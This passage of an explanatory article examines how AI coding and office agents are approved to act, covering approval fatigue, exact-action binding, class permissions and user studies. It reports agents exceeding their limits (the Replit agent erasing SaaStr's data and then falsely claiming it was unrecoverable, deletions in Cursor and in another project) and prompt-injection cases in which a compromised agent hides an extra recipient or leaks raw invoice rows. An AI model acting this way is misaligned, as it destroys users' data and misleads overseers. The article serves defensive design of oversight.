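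Users also choose their mode. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a company's customers depend on. Anyone who follows this advice uses manual approval for their riskiest work, where a mistake is more likely to reach level 7.

The rate of harm in manual sessions may not reflect how well people read prompts, because some of the harm may have come from actions that never produced one. In manual mode, a broad allow rule lets commands run without asking anyone, while automatic review ignores the broadest of these rules. Anthropic also doesn't report the number of sessions or any check of the model's grades against human ones. The comparison gives some reason to doubt that manual approval is safer in practice, but it can't establish that automatic review caused the lower rate of harm.

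### Switching the prompts off

People who get tired of requests can stop them altogether. Kiro's `trust-all-tools` setting lets the agent run tools without asking. Giri and Raina found that 13.4% of sessions started with it on, and write that many users turned to it after too many prompts. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Narrowing the default approval makes no difference in those sessions.

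Anthropic also reports a larger figure, 62%, for users who have either used the bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a terminal command. But stopping the prompts for `npm test` gives the agent much less freedom than stopping them all, so the figures on stored rules are more informative. Of active command-line users, 49.5% have written their own allow rule for terminal commands. Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules that allow a whole programming language, which are nearly as broad, at another 43%. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who have written a rule. Either way, many users have replaced narrow approvals with nearly unlimited permission.

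Some people who run agents without approval prompts may have a good reason, such as using a disposable machine where they have little to lose. Some practitioners told Salerno and colleagues in interviews that they pay less attention in controlled environments for that reason. So the share of sessions without prompts is not a measure of fatigue.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging or exposing files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had automatic approval on, and in 31 the approval prompt did not give enough information; some reports involved both. One user of Cursor, another programming agent, turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

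Automatic approval appears in 28% of these reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts. The two figures cover different products and periods, so the similarity means little. But the comparison shows why we can't tell from failures alone whether turning prompts off makes harm more likely. We would also need to know how many sessions without prompts ended well. The reports do show what can happen after people give up on narrow approval. The office manager who starts by checking each invoice and loses patience at the tenth may end up with no limit at all, although a rule for listed suppliers would have kept a limit in place.

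### Asking less without allowing more

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops to ask a person about 200 times less often under automatic review than under manual approval. But automatic review achieves this by letting the agent take actions that no person has individually approved. Other methods reduce interruptions without changing what the person has approved.

One option is batching, where the agent prepares all forty payments and shows the manager a single list with each payee, amount and invoice number. One "yes" would authorize each of those payments once, just as forty separate approvals would. Duplicate bills and unusual amounts might also be easier to spot side by side. But the early invoices have to wait for the late ones, and a forged invoice could be harder to notice as one line among forty.

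When an agent edits files, it can keep working while its changes wait for approval. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, stores an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, including changes that a command's text would not reveal. The agent still needs immediate approval to access sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer user interactions than the usual setup, and the agents succeeded just as often (99%). In another 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still stored separately, so the user could reject them.

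That helps only if the user examines the result. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers said they had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes across many files, so a batch can easily become too big to review well. The method also works only for actions that can wait. The harness can hold a draft email until evening, but it can't take back one the agent has sent.

Clearer requests help people decide better, but they take more work to review. Hossain and colleagues tested a prompt that repeated the user's original restriction, showed the exact action and stated its combined effect with earlier steps. Volunteers who saw it approved 24.2% of unsafe requests, while those who saw the ordinary prompt approved 55.0%. With the clearer prompt, the median decision took 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3, and volunteers rated the work as more demanding. At that pace, reviewing forty invoices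 would take about 22 minutes. A chronological log of the same facts took even longer, at 38.6 seconds per decision. Each volunteer made just 12 decisions, and half of the requests were malicious, so the study doesn't show how people would treat the hundredth such prompt on an ordinary day.

It therefore makes sense to show the longer prompt only where it is likely to matter. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a design that lets the approver accept ordinary requests with one tap, but not requests the harness has flagged as risky. The harness also puts its own warning above the model's description, because a model can write a calm explanation for a dangerous command. The manager could then accept a familiar invoice quickly, but would have to open the details if a supplier's bank account had changed. Every payment would still need approval. The weak point is the flag, because a forged invoice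 that looks ordinary would also get the quick prompt.

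## Should an approval cover one exact action?

A forger can fool a manager with a fake invoice under any kind of approval. If the approval covers one exact payment, the mistake costs 1,840 euros. If it covers every payment until Friday, the forger can send more invoices, and the agent can pay them without further approval.

*Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides for people who program their own agents, recommends that an approval bind one exact effect to one exact state of the world, "never a goal". Someone approving a payment can then judge the actual payee, amount and invoice instead of having to imagine the payments a rule might allow. The harness's check is also simpler because it only has to compare two calls.

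The slides use a July 2025 case in which an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, erased live data belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Its user had repeatedly told it not to change the code. One command, `npm run db:push`, destroyed records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent then falsely claimed that nobody could restore them. No one had seen the exact change before it ran. An approval prompt might have prevented the loss, but probably only if it had listed the records at risk, because `npm run db:push` looks like routine maintenance.

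Even these slides recommend exact approval for only some calls. They let the agent read files and run tests without asking, and create drafts as long as it notifies someone. Emails, grades and software releases need exact approval, while deleting data needs two people or an emergency procedure. Under this scheme, the agent would need the office manager's approval for each of the forty payments but could open the invoices without asking.

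### From a request to a signed payment

Asking about one payment achieves little if the agent can change it afterwards or answer the question itself. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, set two conditions. A compromised agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. The second condition requires *effect binding*, a technical guarantee that an approval is valid only for the action shown to the approver. They break the two conditions down into seven properties, which look like this for the invoice:

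| Property | Applied to the invoice |
|---|---|
| Independence from the agent | The agent cannot forge, give or reuse the manager's approval |
| Effect binding | The payment that runs is the one the manager signed |
| Freshness and single use | The approval expires and works only once |
| Trusted display | Trusted software writes the request from the payment's own details |
| Proof for outsiders | An auditor can check that the manager's device signed this payment |
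| Limits on wider grants | If the manager also allows similar payments, they stay within limits the manager signed |
| Resistance to flooding | The agent cannot win approval by asking over and over |

Their reference design puts a *gateway* between the agent and the bank. This is a program on a separate computer that the agent cannot control, and it does the harness's job for payments. It starts by putting the agent's call into a standard form. To a manager, "1840" and "1,840.00" are the same amount, but a computer comparing text would see two different payments. The gateway therefore writes every call with the same field order and formatting, roughly like this:

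`{"amount":"1840.00","currency":"EUR","invoice":"4711","payee":"(account number)","tool":"pay"}`

It rejects any field it doesn't recognize. It also records who is asking, in which session, and when the request expires.

Next, the gateway computes a *digest*, a short fingerprint of the standard form. If *S*(*a*) is the standard form of a call *a*, its digest is

*d*(*a*) = SHA-256(*S*(*a*)),

where SHA-256 is a public function that turns any text into 256 bits. Changing 1,840 to 2,840 produces a completely different digest, and the design assumes that nobody can find two calls with the same one.

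The manager can't read a digest, so the gateway also makes a card from the same standard form. The card's title lists every account that would receive money, and the gateway makes hidden characters visible. Any explanation the agent adds, such as "final reminder, pay today", stays collapsed under a label marking it as untrusted. Different calls must produce different cards, because otherwise the manager could look at one payment and sign another.

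If the manager agrees, their phone signs the request with a passkey, a secret key held on the device. In simplified form, it signs the value

*c* = SHA-256(*d*(*a*), *i*, *n*),

where *i* identifies the request and *n* is a one-time number. If the company really owes the same supplier 1,840 euros twice, the manager has to sign twice. The expiry prevents the agent from saving an approval for a more convenient moment. UT Austin's sample code allows 15 minutes.

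The agent holds only a reference number throughout. When it submits that number, the gateway marks the approval as used and runs the payment it stored at the start. If the agent resends the details with a different amount, the digests differ and nothing runs. The gateway marks the approval and claims the payment in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous attempts can't both succeed. The computing takes a few milliseconds, so nearly all the delay comes from waiting for the person to decide.

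A one-time approval also needs a rule for failed attempts. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about what agents may do, includes a theorem that each permit allows at most one attempt at one operation with its exact arguments, even if the tool fails. If the bank's reply gets lost, the agent cannot try again with the old permit. That avoids paying the supplier twice, but the agent has to ask the manager again before it can retry.

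A digest can still match after circumstances have changed. UT Austin therefore recommends checking the circumstances again just before the agent acts, for example by making sure nobody has already paid the invoice. If anything has changed, the agent has to prepare a new request.

*Approval Laundering* proposes a token that names the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry. In principle, this would stop a subagent or a later session from using an approval meant for something else. The prototype is unfinished. Its interactive part creates a token from whatever request it receives, without first confirming that a person approved it. It also relies on a shared secret key, so anyone who can check a token can also forge one. A passkey avoids this problem because an auditor can verify its signatures with a public key, which cannot create new ones. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026),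 an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft, proposes a portable record of this kind. The IETF publishes internet standards, but this draft is only a proposal.

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols, to prove that in their design a payment runs only if the manager approved that payment. The proof assumes that the manager decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation, that nobody else registers a key in the manager's name first, and that the page shows the card that matches what the phone signs. The last assumption is necessary because the phone doesn't display what it is signing. Engineers can work on the second and third assumptions, but the first depends on how a manager reads the card, possibly while tired, and no proof can establish that. In scripted attacks, the design stopped a compromised agent from altering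 or reusing an approved call, but flooding a simulated person with requests still sometimes won approval.

### Dynamic linking in European payments

European payment law already requires something similar for online payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) sets rules for strong customer authentication, in which a bank checks at least two independent things, such as a password and the customer's phone. The check produces a code that authorizes the payment. Under Article 5, on *dynamic linking*, the payer must be able to see the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once.

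A thief who intercepts the code for the 1,840-euro payment therefore can't use it to pay another account. But the legal rule covers fewer details than the gateway does. It ties the code only to the amount and the payee, so the code would still match if the agent paid the right supplier the right sum for the wrong invoice. The rule also leaves the technical method open. The European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* allows a code calculated from part of the payee's account number, or none of it, as long as the bank meets Article 5's requirements in some other way.

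One code can also cover a batch, such as the forty March invoices, if it is specific to the total and the payees. EBA's *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* explains that the bank has to link the code to every payee, and that adding, removing or changing a single account number invalidates it. The manager could therefore approve forty exact payments at once, provided the list is final. The wording does seem to leave a gap, because the agent could move 500 euros from one listed supplier to another without changing the total or the payees. A digest of the complete list, including each amount, would detect this change.

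The law also makes exceptions. A bank may skip the check for payments to payees the customer has listed, or for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, although the customer must pass the full check to set up either arrangement. It may also skip the check for online payments of up to 30 euros, as long as their running total or number stays within a limit. Special payment systems for businesses can be exempt if the authorities consider them equally secure. Lawmakers made exact approval the default and relaxed it where they judged the risk low. That is a good precedent for approving exact payments by default, but not for requiring a new approval every time.

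These rules are due for replacement. In *Two EU sites, two clocks*, Berryman (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on the new texts on 29 October 2026. As of 2 November, the European Parliament still had to vote on them, and none had become law.

### What agent software runs after a "yes"

Kodathala and colleagues also tested whether existing agent toolkits run the call that a person approved. They replaced the language model with a simple stand-in, so the results depended only on the surrounding software. The test was possible for eight approval mechanisms, of which three passed, one partly passed and four failed. A mechanism failed if someone without access to its underlying database could change the call after approval.

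| Mechanism | Binding | What happens after approval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | Rejects a call whose arguments have changed |
| AutoGen's code approval | Pass | Runs exactly the approved code |
| MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools | Pass | Keeps the arguments on the server |
| Google ADK | Partial | Rejects mismatched answers, but someone who can edit the session database can change the call |
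| LangGraph | Fail | Runs whatever arguments are in the saved session |
| Agno | Fail | Runs whatever arguments are in the saved session |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | Runs arguments from a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI's approval hook | Fail | A later script can change arguments that an earlier one approved |

In five of the toolkits, an approval could also be used more than once, because restoring an earlier state of the session let the approved call run again. The manager could therefore approve one payment and have it made twice. None of the seven mechanisms tested for flooding limited the number of pending requests within a run.

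A failing result means that a gap exists, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Developers can close several of these gaps themselves, for example by restricting who can resume a paused session. Kodathala and colleagues did not run Claude Code, Codex or Cursor in the audit. They also chose the criteria and built the design that meets them, which might make other products look worse. But the failures are specific enough for others to reproduce, and the team published the code for doing so.

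Wang and colleagues found that LangChain's approval function and ChatGPT Actions tie approval to the type of tool rather than the exact command. When the approval is for "send email", the approver may see the recipient, but the approval isn't tied to that recipient.

### Who writes the request

Binding an approval to one exact action can't help if the approver misunderstands the action. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent adds a blind copy to an address of its own, then describes the message accurately but leaves out the extra recipient. Kodathala and colleagues showed this request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw a card generated from the actual tool call.

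The full test included 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled them. The models caught 30% of the attacks with only the agent's description and 98% with the trusted card. The 30% rate mainly reflects missing information, since a model can't object to a recipient that the description leaves out. In one case, an attack and a harmless request had identical descriptions.

The card also made the models refuse 16% of the harmless requests, up from none. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used dummy text such as "<report placeholder>" in place of real messages. The card displayed this text, and the models cited it in 88 of 103 refusals. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. Still, a real card could cause similar refusals if it showed internal codes or file names that the approver didn't recognize.

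These experiments tested models, not people, and the 98% applies to models comparing a short task with a card under instructions to give a decision and a reason. Anthropic's testers saw the dangerous command itself rather than an agent's flattering description of it, and most still approved it. An accurate card is necessary for informed approval, but there isn't yet good evidence of how much it would improve people's decisions.

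### Identical commands with different effects

Despite its name, effect binding covers the call but not everything the call causes, so the commit that included an extra file would have passed every digest check.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more destructive example. A user asks an agent to remove temporary build files and rebuild a program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. A separate file of instructions, the Makefile, determines what that command deletes. The same command could remove the temporary files in one project, and the source code and the project's history in another. The gateway could include the Makefile in the digest to detect changes made after approval, but the approver still wouldn't know what the original Makefile did.

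The Caper system runs a command in an isolated workspace before deciding whether to approve it. It first takes a snapshot of the workspace, then runs the command and records which files it changes, which secrets it reads and which network connections it attempts. A second model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. If that model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

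Wu, Chen and colleagues tested Caper on 102 dangerous tasks, each with a harmless twin that had the same request and command but different code behind it. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the twins. Without the report of effects, the same approving model blocked 61.8% of the twins, because it leaned toward blocking and could not tell the two apart. Asking a model to predict the effects instead of observing them prevented about as much harm but still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

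In one case, a user asked an agent to run `make migrate` to update a database, but the command also deleted three tables. Claude Code's automatic reviewer allowed it. Caper detected that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes and blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part that performed the update. An approval covering exactly `make migrate` would have matched the user's request but still allowed the tables to be deleted.

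Running a command first only works if somebody can undo it. Restoring a snapshot can't recall an email or a bank transfer, so Wu, Chen and colleagues cut the workspace off from the network. An accounting program might rehearse the 1,840-euro payment on a copy of its records and reveal the automatic reorder, but it couldn't rehearse the transfer itself. Caper also observes only one run, so a malicious program could behave well in the rehearsal and cause harm later. The tests used a model as the approver, so they don't show whether people would use such a report well.

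### When a permitted step completes a forbidden job

Even a call with no side effects can be wrong because of what came before it. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may send email, and the file name is unremarkable. But sending the file would give the auditor the raw rows, which the user prohibited.

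They call this a cumulative violation, because nobody can recognize it from the last action alone. A payment to a forbidden account is a local violation, which the approver can see on an exact card. For `report.csv`, the approver also needs to know where the contents came from. A digest of the file would guarantee that the auditor received the same file the manager approved, including the raw rows.

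In a study published in November 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the approval prompt, including the plain one and the slower, clearer one from the previous section. Twenty of the 80 volunteers used each version, and together the volunteers made 960 decisions. One version added only the exact arguments to the plain prompt. Another also showed the user's original restriction and a chronological log of earlier steps. The clearer prompt, called "linked history" in the table, had the same facts as the log but connected them to the pending action, for example by stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

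| Version | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Log in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Linked history | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The second row is the closest this study comes to testing an exact-action card on people. Participants who saw the exact arguments still approved 43.3% of unsafe requests, which is modestly better than with the plain prompt but much worse than the language models did. The two results don't conflict, because the tasks were different and most of the violations here depended on earlier steps. But they suggest that showing the exact details of one call solves only part of the approver's problem.

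Most of the remaining improvement came from simply showing people the restriction and the history. The extra gain from linking the facts is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate it at 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Linking did not help with violations that ran through several intermediate steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. One sentence about a file's origin may not be enough when the data has passed through several files.

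Half of the requests in the study were unsafe. Suppose that in ordinary work only 10 of 1,000 were, and that people refused each kind at the same rate as in the study. People shown the linked history would then stop about three more unsafe actions than people shown the plain prompt, and block about 58 more harmless ones. Reviewing all 1,000 requests would take nearly five more hours at the median pace. That could be worthwhile for large transfers or confidential files, but hardly for routine messages. In practice, people who rarely see a dangerous request would probably become less suspicious, so they might refuse fewer requests, both unsafe and harmless.

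Software can do some of this checking without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files the agent used to make each new file, and compares a proposed action with the user's restriction. When the monitor could block actions, one agent produced unsafe effects in 6 of 120 malicious runs, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless runs, down from 104. In a separate test, the monitor caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 without its memory of earlier steps. So an exact approval for `report.csv` needs a fairly complete record of how the agent made the file. When the researchers removed part of that record, the monitor caught 51 of the 80, and blocking every uncertain action reduced the share of harmless runs completed to 76.7%.

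## Can one approval cover a class of actions?

An office manager who has dealt with the same ten suppliers for years would probably rather approve payments to them once than sign forty requests. A class approval allows this, but the risk it adds depends on how the class is defined. A rule can define the class by a tool, a pattern in the tool's arguments, the files or people involved, or a consequence such as spending money.

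### Why a tool's name is a poor boundary

The simplest rule allows every use of one tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a product. The agent requests permission to search for prices in `/project/sales/`, and the user, tired of prompts, chooses "Always Allow" for the search tool. Later the agent searches `/home/`, where the user keeps private files. The harness doesn't prompt the user again, because the tool has the same name in both calls. If the user has also allowed the email tool, the agent can send what it finds to anyone.

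Storing the rule for a single project limits when the agent may search without asking, but not where it may search. Approving a tool by name can also allow actions with very different effects, since permission for a general file tool may cover both listing a folder and deleting it.

Claude Code can restrict its own file tools to particular folders. For tools it reaches through MCP, the standard for connecting agents to outside services, Anthropic's documentation describes allow rules that name a server or its tools, but not the tools' arguments. Someone who allows an accounting server's payment tool therefore allows it for every payee and every amount. Anthropic explains a similar limit on built-in tools by saying that one safe argument doesn't make the whole call safe. For instance, a rule that allowed payments in euros would still allow any payee.

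### Patterns in a command

Many programming agents do most of their work through typed commands, so users often define a class of actions by how the command begins. In Claude Code, a star in a rule stands for any text. `git log *` allows commands that display a project's history, while `git *` allows every git command, including those that discard unsaved work. Even `git * main` can let git run another program, because the star also matches an option that makes git do this. Claude Code warns users about such rules when it starts.

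A pattern can also miss commands its author meant to include. Anthropic calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". For example, a rule meant to allow downloads only from `http://github.com/` doesn't match the same address with `https`, or a command with an extra option before the address. A miss like this only causes an unnecessary prompt in an allow rule, but it can let a forbidden command through in a deny rule.

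The widest patterns cover programs that run other programs. `devbox run *` covers `devbox run rm -rf .`, which tries to delete everything in the current folder, even though the rule looks like permission to use one developer tool. Rules for programming languages have the same problem, and they are common. In Anthropic's June 2026 figures, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had their own rule for terminal commands, and the figures suggest that nearly all of these users had one this broad.

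That assumes the 5% who allow any command and the 43% who allow a programming language are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests. If they are shares of only the rule writers, just under half of the rule writers had such a rule. The people counted may also have many narrow rules, but those don't restrict a broad one, because the agent may do anything that at least one rule allows. The share of users with rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

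People may write such broad patterns partly because narrow ones often can't be reused. An agent often writes a short Python script for one purpose and never uses it again, so a rule that approves one script won't match the next. When rules can match only the text of a command, the user has few options between approving each script and allowing all Python.

### Files, accounts and recipients

A rule about a resource can apply no matter which tool the agent uses. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where agents may edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder. One reason is that the agent's settings may be stored there, and an agent that can edit them could give itself more permissions.

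Resource rules soon need exceptions. Suppose the manager lets the agent read `/finance/` but not `/finance/payroll/`, and then allows one payroll file. In YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues' file system that stores an agent's changes separately, the most specific rule wins, so the agent can read that file. In Claude Code, a ban always overrides a permission, so the agent can't. Claude Code's approach is safer if the manager has forgotten an old permission, but it makes small exceptions harder.

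Overlapping permissions are hard to take back. *AC4A* (2026) presents a system that lets a user grant an agent access to a calendar for July only. If two permissions cover July, removing one may leave the agent with access through the other, and the user has to notice the remaining permission.

A call doesn't always show whose resource it affects. For example, an agent on a shared computer might cancel a job by its number, which doesn't show whether the job belongs to the agent's user. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested this with models that check an agent's calls. Even with explicit rules about what the agent could cancel, the models missed 60% of unauthorized cancellations. They missed 4% when they could also read the results of the agent's earlier queries. So a harness can't apply even a clear rule like "cancel only my own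 jobs" from the command alone.

### Spending, sending, deleting and reading

Most people find a rule about consequences easier to understand than one about folders and command patterns. Such a rule might allow an agent to read but not delete, or require it to ask before spending money. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of software practitioners said they were more comfortable with read-only permissions. However, an agent can still do harm by reading private messages or passwords.

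To apply such a rule, the harness has to know what each tool does. Under MCP, a tool's developer can label it as read-only or destructive, and a tool without a label counts as destructive. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 41 open-source applications and toolkits that run agents, and in 39 of them a "destructive" label had no effect. They then paired the 25 applications in this group with a sample of tools that can delete data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. In 60.7% of the pairs, the default settings let the tool run without human approval.

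If every application asked about all tools except those labeled read-only or non-destructive, that share would fall to 5.4%. The remaining 5.4% comes mostly from destructive tools wrongly labeled as safe. Prompts for harmless tools would also become much more common, because so many developers leave their tools unlabeled. Among tools that had looked possibly destructive but turned out not to be, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

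Yan tried using a language model to supply the labels, based on each tool's name, description and input format. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each type of action, the rules applied with these labels missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised needless interruptions to 7%. Because the model labeled tools rather than individual calls, it also couldn't distinguish a harmless use of a general-purpose tool from a dangerous one.

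### A boundary with four coordinates

ConLeash, the system that Li and colleagues published in May 2026, combines several of these ways of drawing a class. It sits between an agent and its MCP tools and describes each call by four coordinates:

- *Input scope* (*i*) is where the data comes from, such as one file, its folder or anywhere on the computer.
- *Destination* (*o*) is where the result goes, such as the agent's own working context or the public internet.
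- *Sensitivity* (*s*) records whether the data is sensitive.
- *Effects* (*E*) are what the call does: read, write, delete, run code or start another process.

An approval creates a boundary with the same four coordinates. A call (*i*, *o*, *s*, *E*) lies within an approved boundary (*i*′, *o*′, *s*′, *E*′) exactly when

*i* ⊑ *i*′, *o* ⊑ *o*′, *s* ⊆ *s*′ and *E* ⊆ *E*′,

where ⊑ means "is the same as or narrower than". One file is narrower than its folder, and the folder is narrower than the whole computer. Some pairs have no order at all, such as the agent's context and the internet. Boundaries ordered in this way form what mathematicians call a lattice. The coordinates don't identify which folder the user approved, so ConLeash can also attach a path.

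Suppose the user has allowed searches in `/project/sales/` and has marked nothing in `/home/` as sensitive. The agent first searches a single price list in the sales folder, and later searches all of `/home/`.

| | Approved boundary | Search of the price list | Search of `/home/` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input scope | One folder | One file: within | Whole computer: outside |
| Destination | Agent's context | Agent's context: within | Agent's context: within |
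| Sensitivity | Not sensitive | Not sensitive: within | Not sensitive: within |
| Effects | Read | Read: within | Read: within |
| Path | `/project/sales/*` | Matches | Doesn't match |
| Result | | Runs | ConLeash asks |

A call has to pass every check, so the input scope alone stops the search of `/home/`. A password file inside the sales folder would also cause a prompt, because it would fail the sensitivity check.

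When a call falls outside the existing boundaries, ConLeash offers the user a choice of narrower and wider ones. If the agent wants to read `/project/src/lib/utils.py`, the user might allow only that file, everything in `lib`, or everything under `src`. Choosing a wider folder doesn't give the agent permission to write. For an email, an option can limit both which files the agent may attach and who may receive them, and "Always Allow" then applies only within those limits.

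Users can also set limits that no later approval overrides, such as never sending files from outside `/project/` to external recipients. ConLeash tracks sensitive data to enforce these limits. If the agent compresses a sensitive file, the archive counts as sensitive too, so the agent can't get around the limit by emailing the archive.

Some choices in ConLeash's ordering are debatable. For example, it treats the internal network as narrower than the public internet, so a boundary that includes the internet also covers internal addresses. A manager who lets an agent send data to outside websites may not want it to contact the company's own servers.

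### How well the boundaries work

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 traces, which are prepared sequences of tool calls, containing 3,538 calls in total. In 203 traces every call stayed within what the user had approved. In 640 the agent went beyond an approved boundary, and in 141 it broke one of the fixed limits. ConLeash let through 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught 99.4% of the escalations. But errors add up over a longer job, and ConLeash handled every call correctly in only 82.6% of the traces that used tools from several servers.

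These results mainly show that ConLeash applies its own definition consistently. A language model wrote the traces, and the researchers worked out the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's authorization process. The test can't show whether users would set the same boundaries.

ConLeash also depends on a language model to translate each call into coordinates, which it then compares using fixed logic. If the model describes a call wrongly, the comparison can give the wrong answer even when its logic is correct. The translation takes 4.69 seconds, while the comparison takes 8.2 milliseconds. Li and colleagues expect that preparing and storing translations in advance would remove most of the delay.

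The second test used 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. The researchers identified 291 boundary crossings among 1,435 tool calls. In one, an agent working on project A deleted a folder in project B. ConLeash caught 278 of the crossings (95.5%). "Always Allow" for a whole tool could not catch any, because such a rule sets no boundaries within the tool. Claude Code's automatic review caught six, but it checks whether an action is dangerous, not whether it goes beyond an earlier approval.

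The researchers, not the developers, decided what counted as a crossing. With 291 crossings in 50 sessions, ConLeash would have interrupted a developer about six times per session. If the developers didn't mind most of those actions, that is a lot of unnecessary interruptions. The published results for these sessions also don't show how many prompts ConLeash would have added for calls that stayed within bounds.

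In a study, 16 people tried both ConLeash, which puts a boundary on each lasting permission, and an ordinary prompt offering "Allow", "Deny" or "Always Allow". Before the study, 13 of them said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. ConLeash let 41.9% of tool calls run under earlier approvals. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

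Participants also wrote 48 fixed limits in their own words, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them. The failures included "don't touch my photos", which was too vague for it to interpret. ConLeash also can't yet express a limit such as "allow for today".

People were willing to use narrower classes when the prompt offered them. But the study was small, an author moderated each session, and the reported results don't include how often participants refused an action that crossed a boundary. The study is good evidence that people like scoped permissions, but it only weakly supports the claim that these permissions make them safer.

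### An experiment with standing rules

Yan did measure how much people blocked, and the results were less encouraging. In August 2026, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

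One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories, such as adding a trip to the calendar, ran automatically.

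| | Asked every time | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After statistical adjustment, the people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided every time (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

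Using rules instead of deciding every time saved an adjusted 12.9 seconds after accounting for the time spent writing the rules, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. The saving would probably grow over weeks of use, since people write the rules once, but approval fatigue could grow too.

### Why "ask" is not a class approval

The participants wrote 140 rules, four each, and chose "ask" for 114 of them. An "ask" rule authorizes nothing in advance because it postpones the decision until the agent proposes an action, which is how approval worked for the first group. Only 10 rules approved a class of actions, and the other 16 were bans.

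The allow rules caused little of the damage. The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total, and 148 went ahead. Participants approved 133 of these at a prompt, and only 15 ran under an allow rule. Even if the harness had blocked those 15, this group would have let through 54% of the overreach actions, compared with about 40% for people who decided every time.

"Allow" and "never" rules, which people set in advance, blocked 31 of the 46 overreach actions they decided (67%). At the prompts, the same group refused 66 of 199 (33%). The comparison isn't entirely fair, since cautious people are more likely to choose "never", and the bans also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. Still, people allowed most of the overreach when deciding on the spot, so it's hard to blame advance decisions for it.

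It is unclear why they approved so much at the prompts. They had seen fewer prompts than the first group, so the number of prompts doesn't explain it. Their written rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment didn't test that. They reported about as much control as the other groups, even though they blocked less.

Four categories were also too few to separate wanted actions from unwanted ones. The spending category included the $35 airport ride the user had requested and an unrequested lounge pass, so neither "allow" nor "never" could permit the ride while blocking the pass. A rule that specified the purpose or payee could have done so, which is how the manager's supplier list works.

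Coarse categories don't fully explain people's choices. Only 10 of 35 people chose "never" for actions involving private information, even though every such action was overreach and "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate. But people had to choose before they knew what the assistant would do, and "ask" is a reasonable answer to an unknown request.

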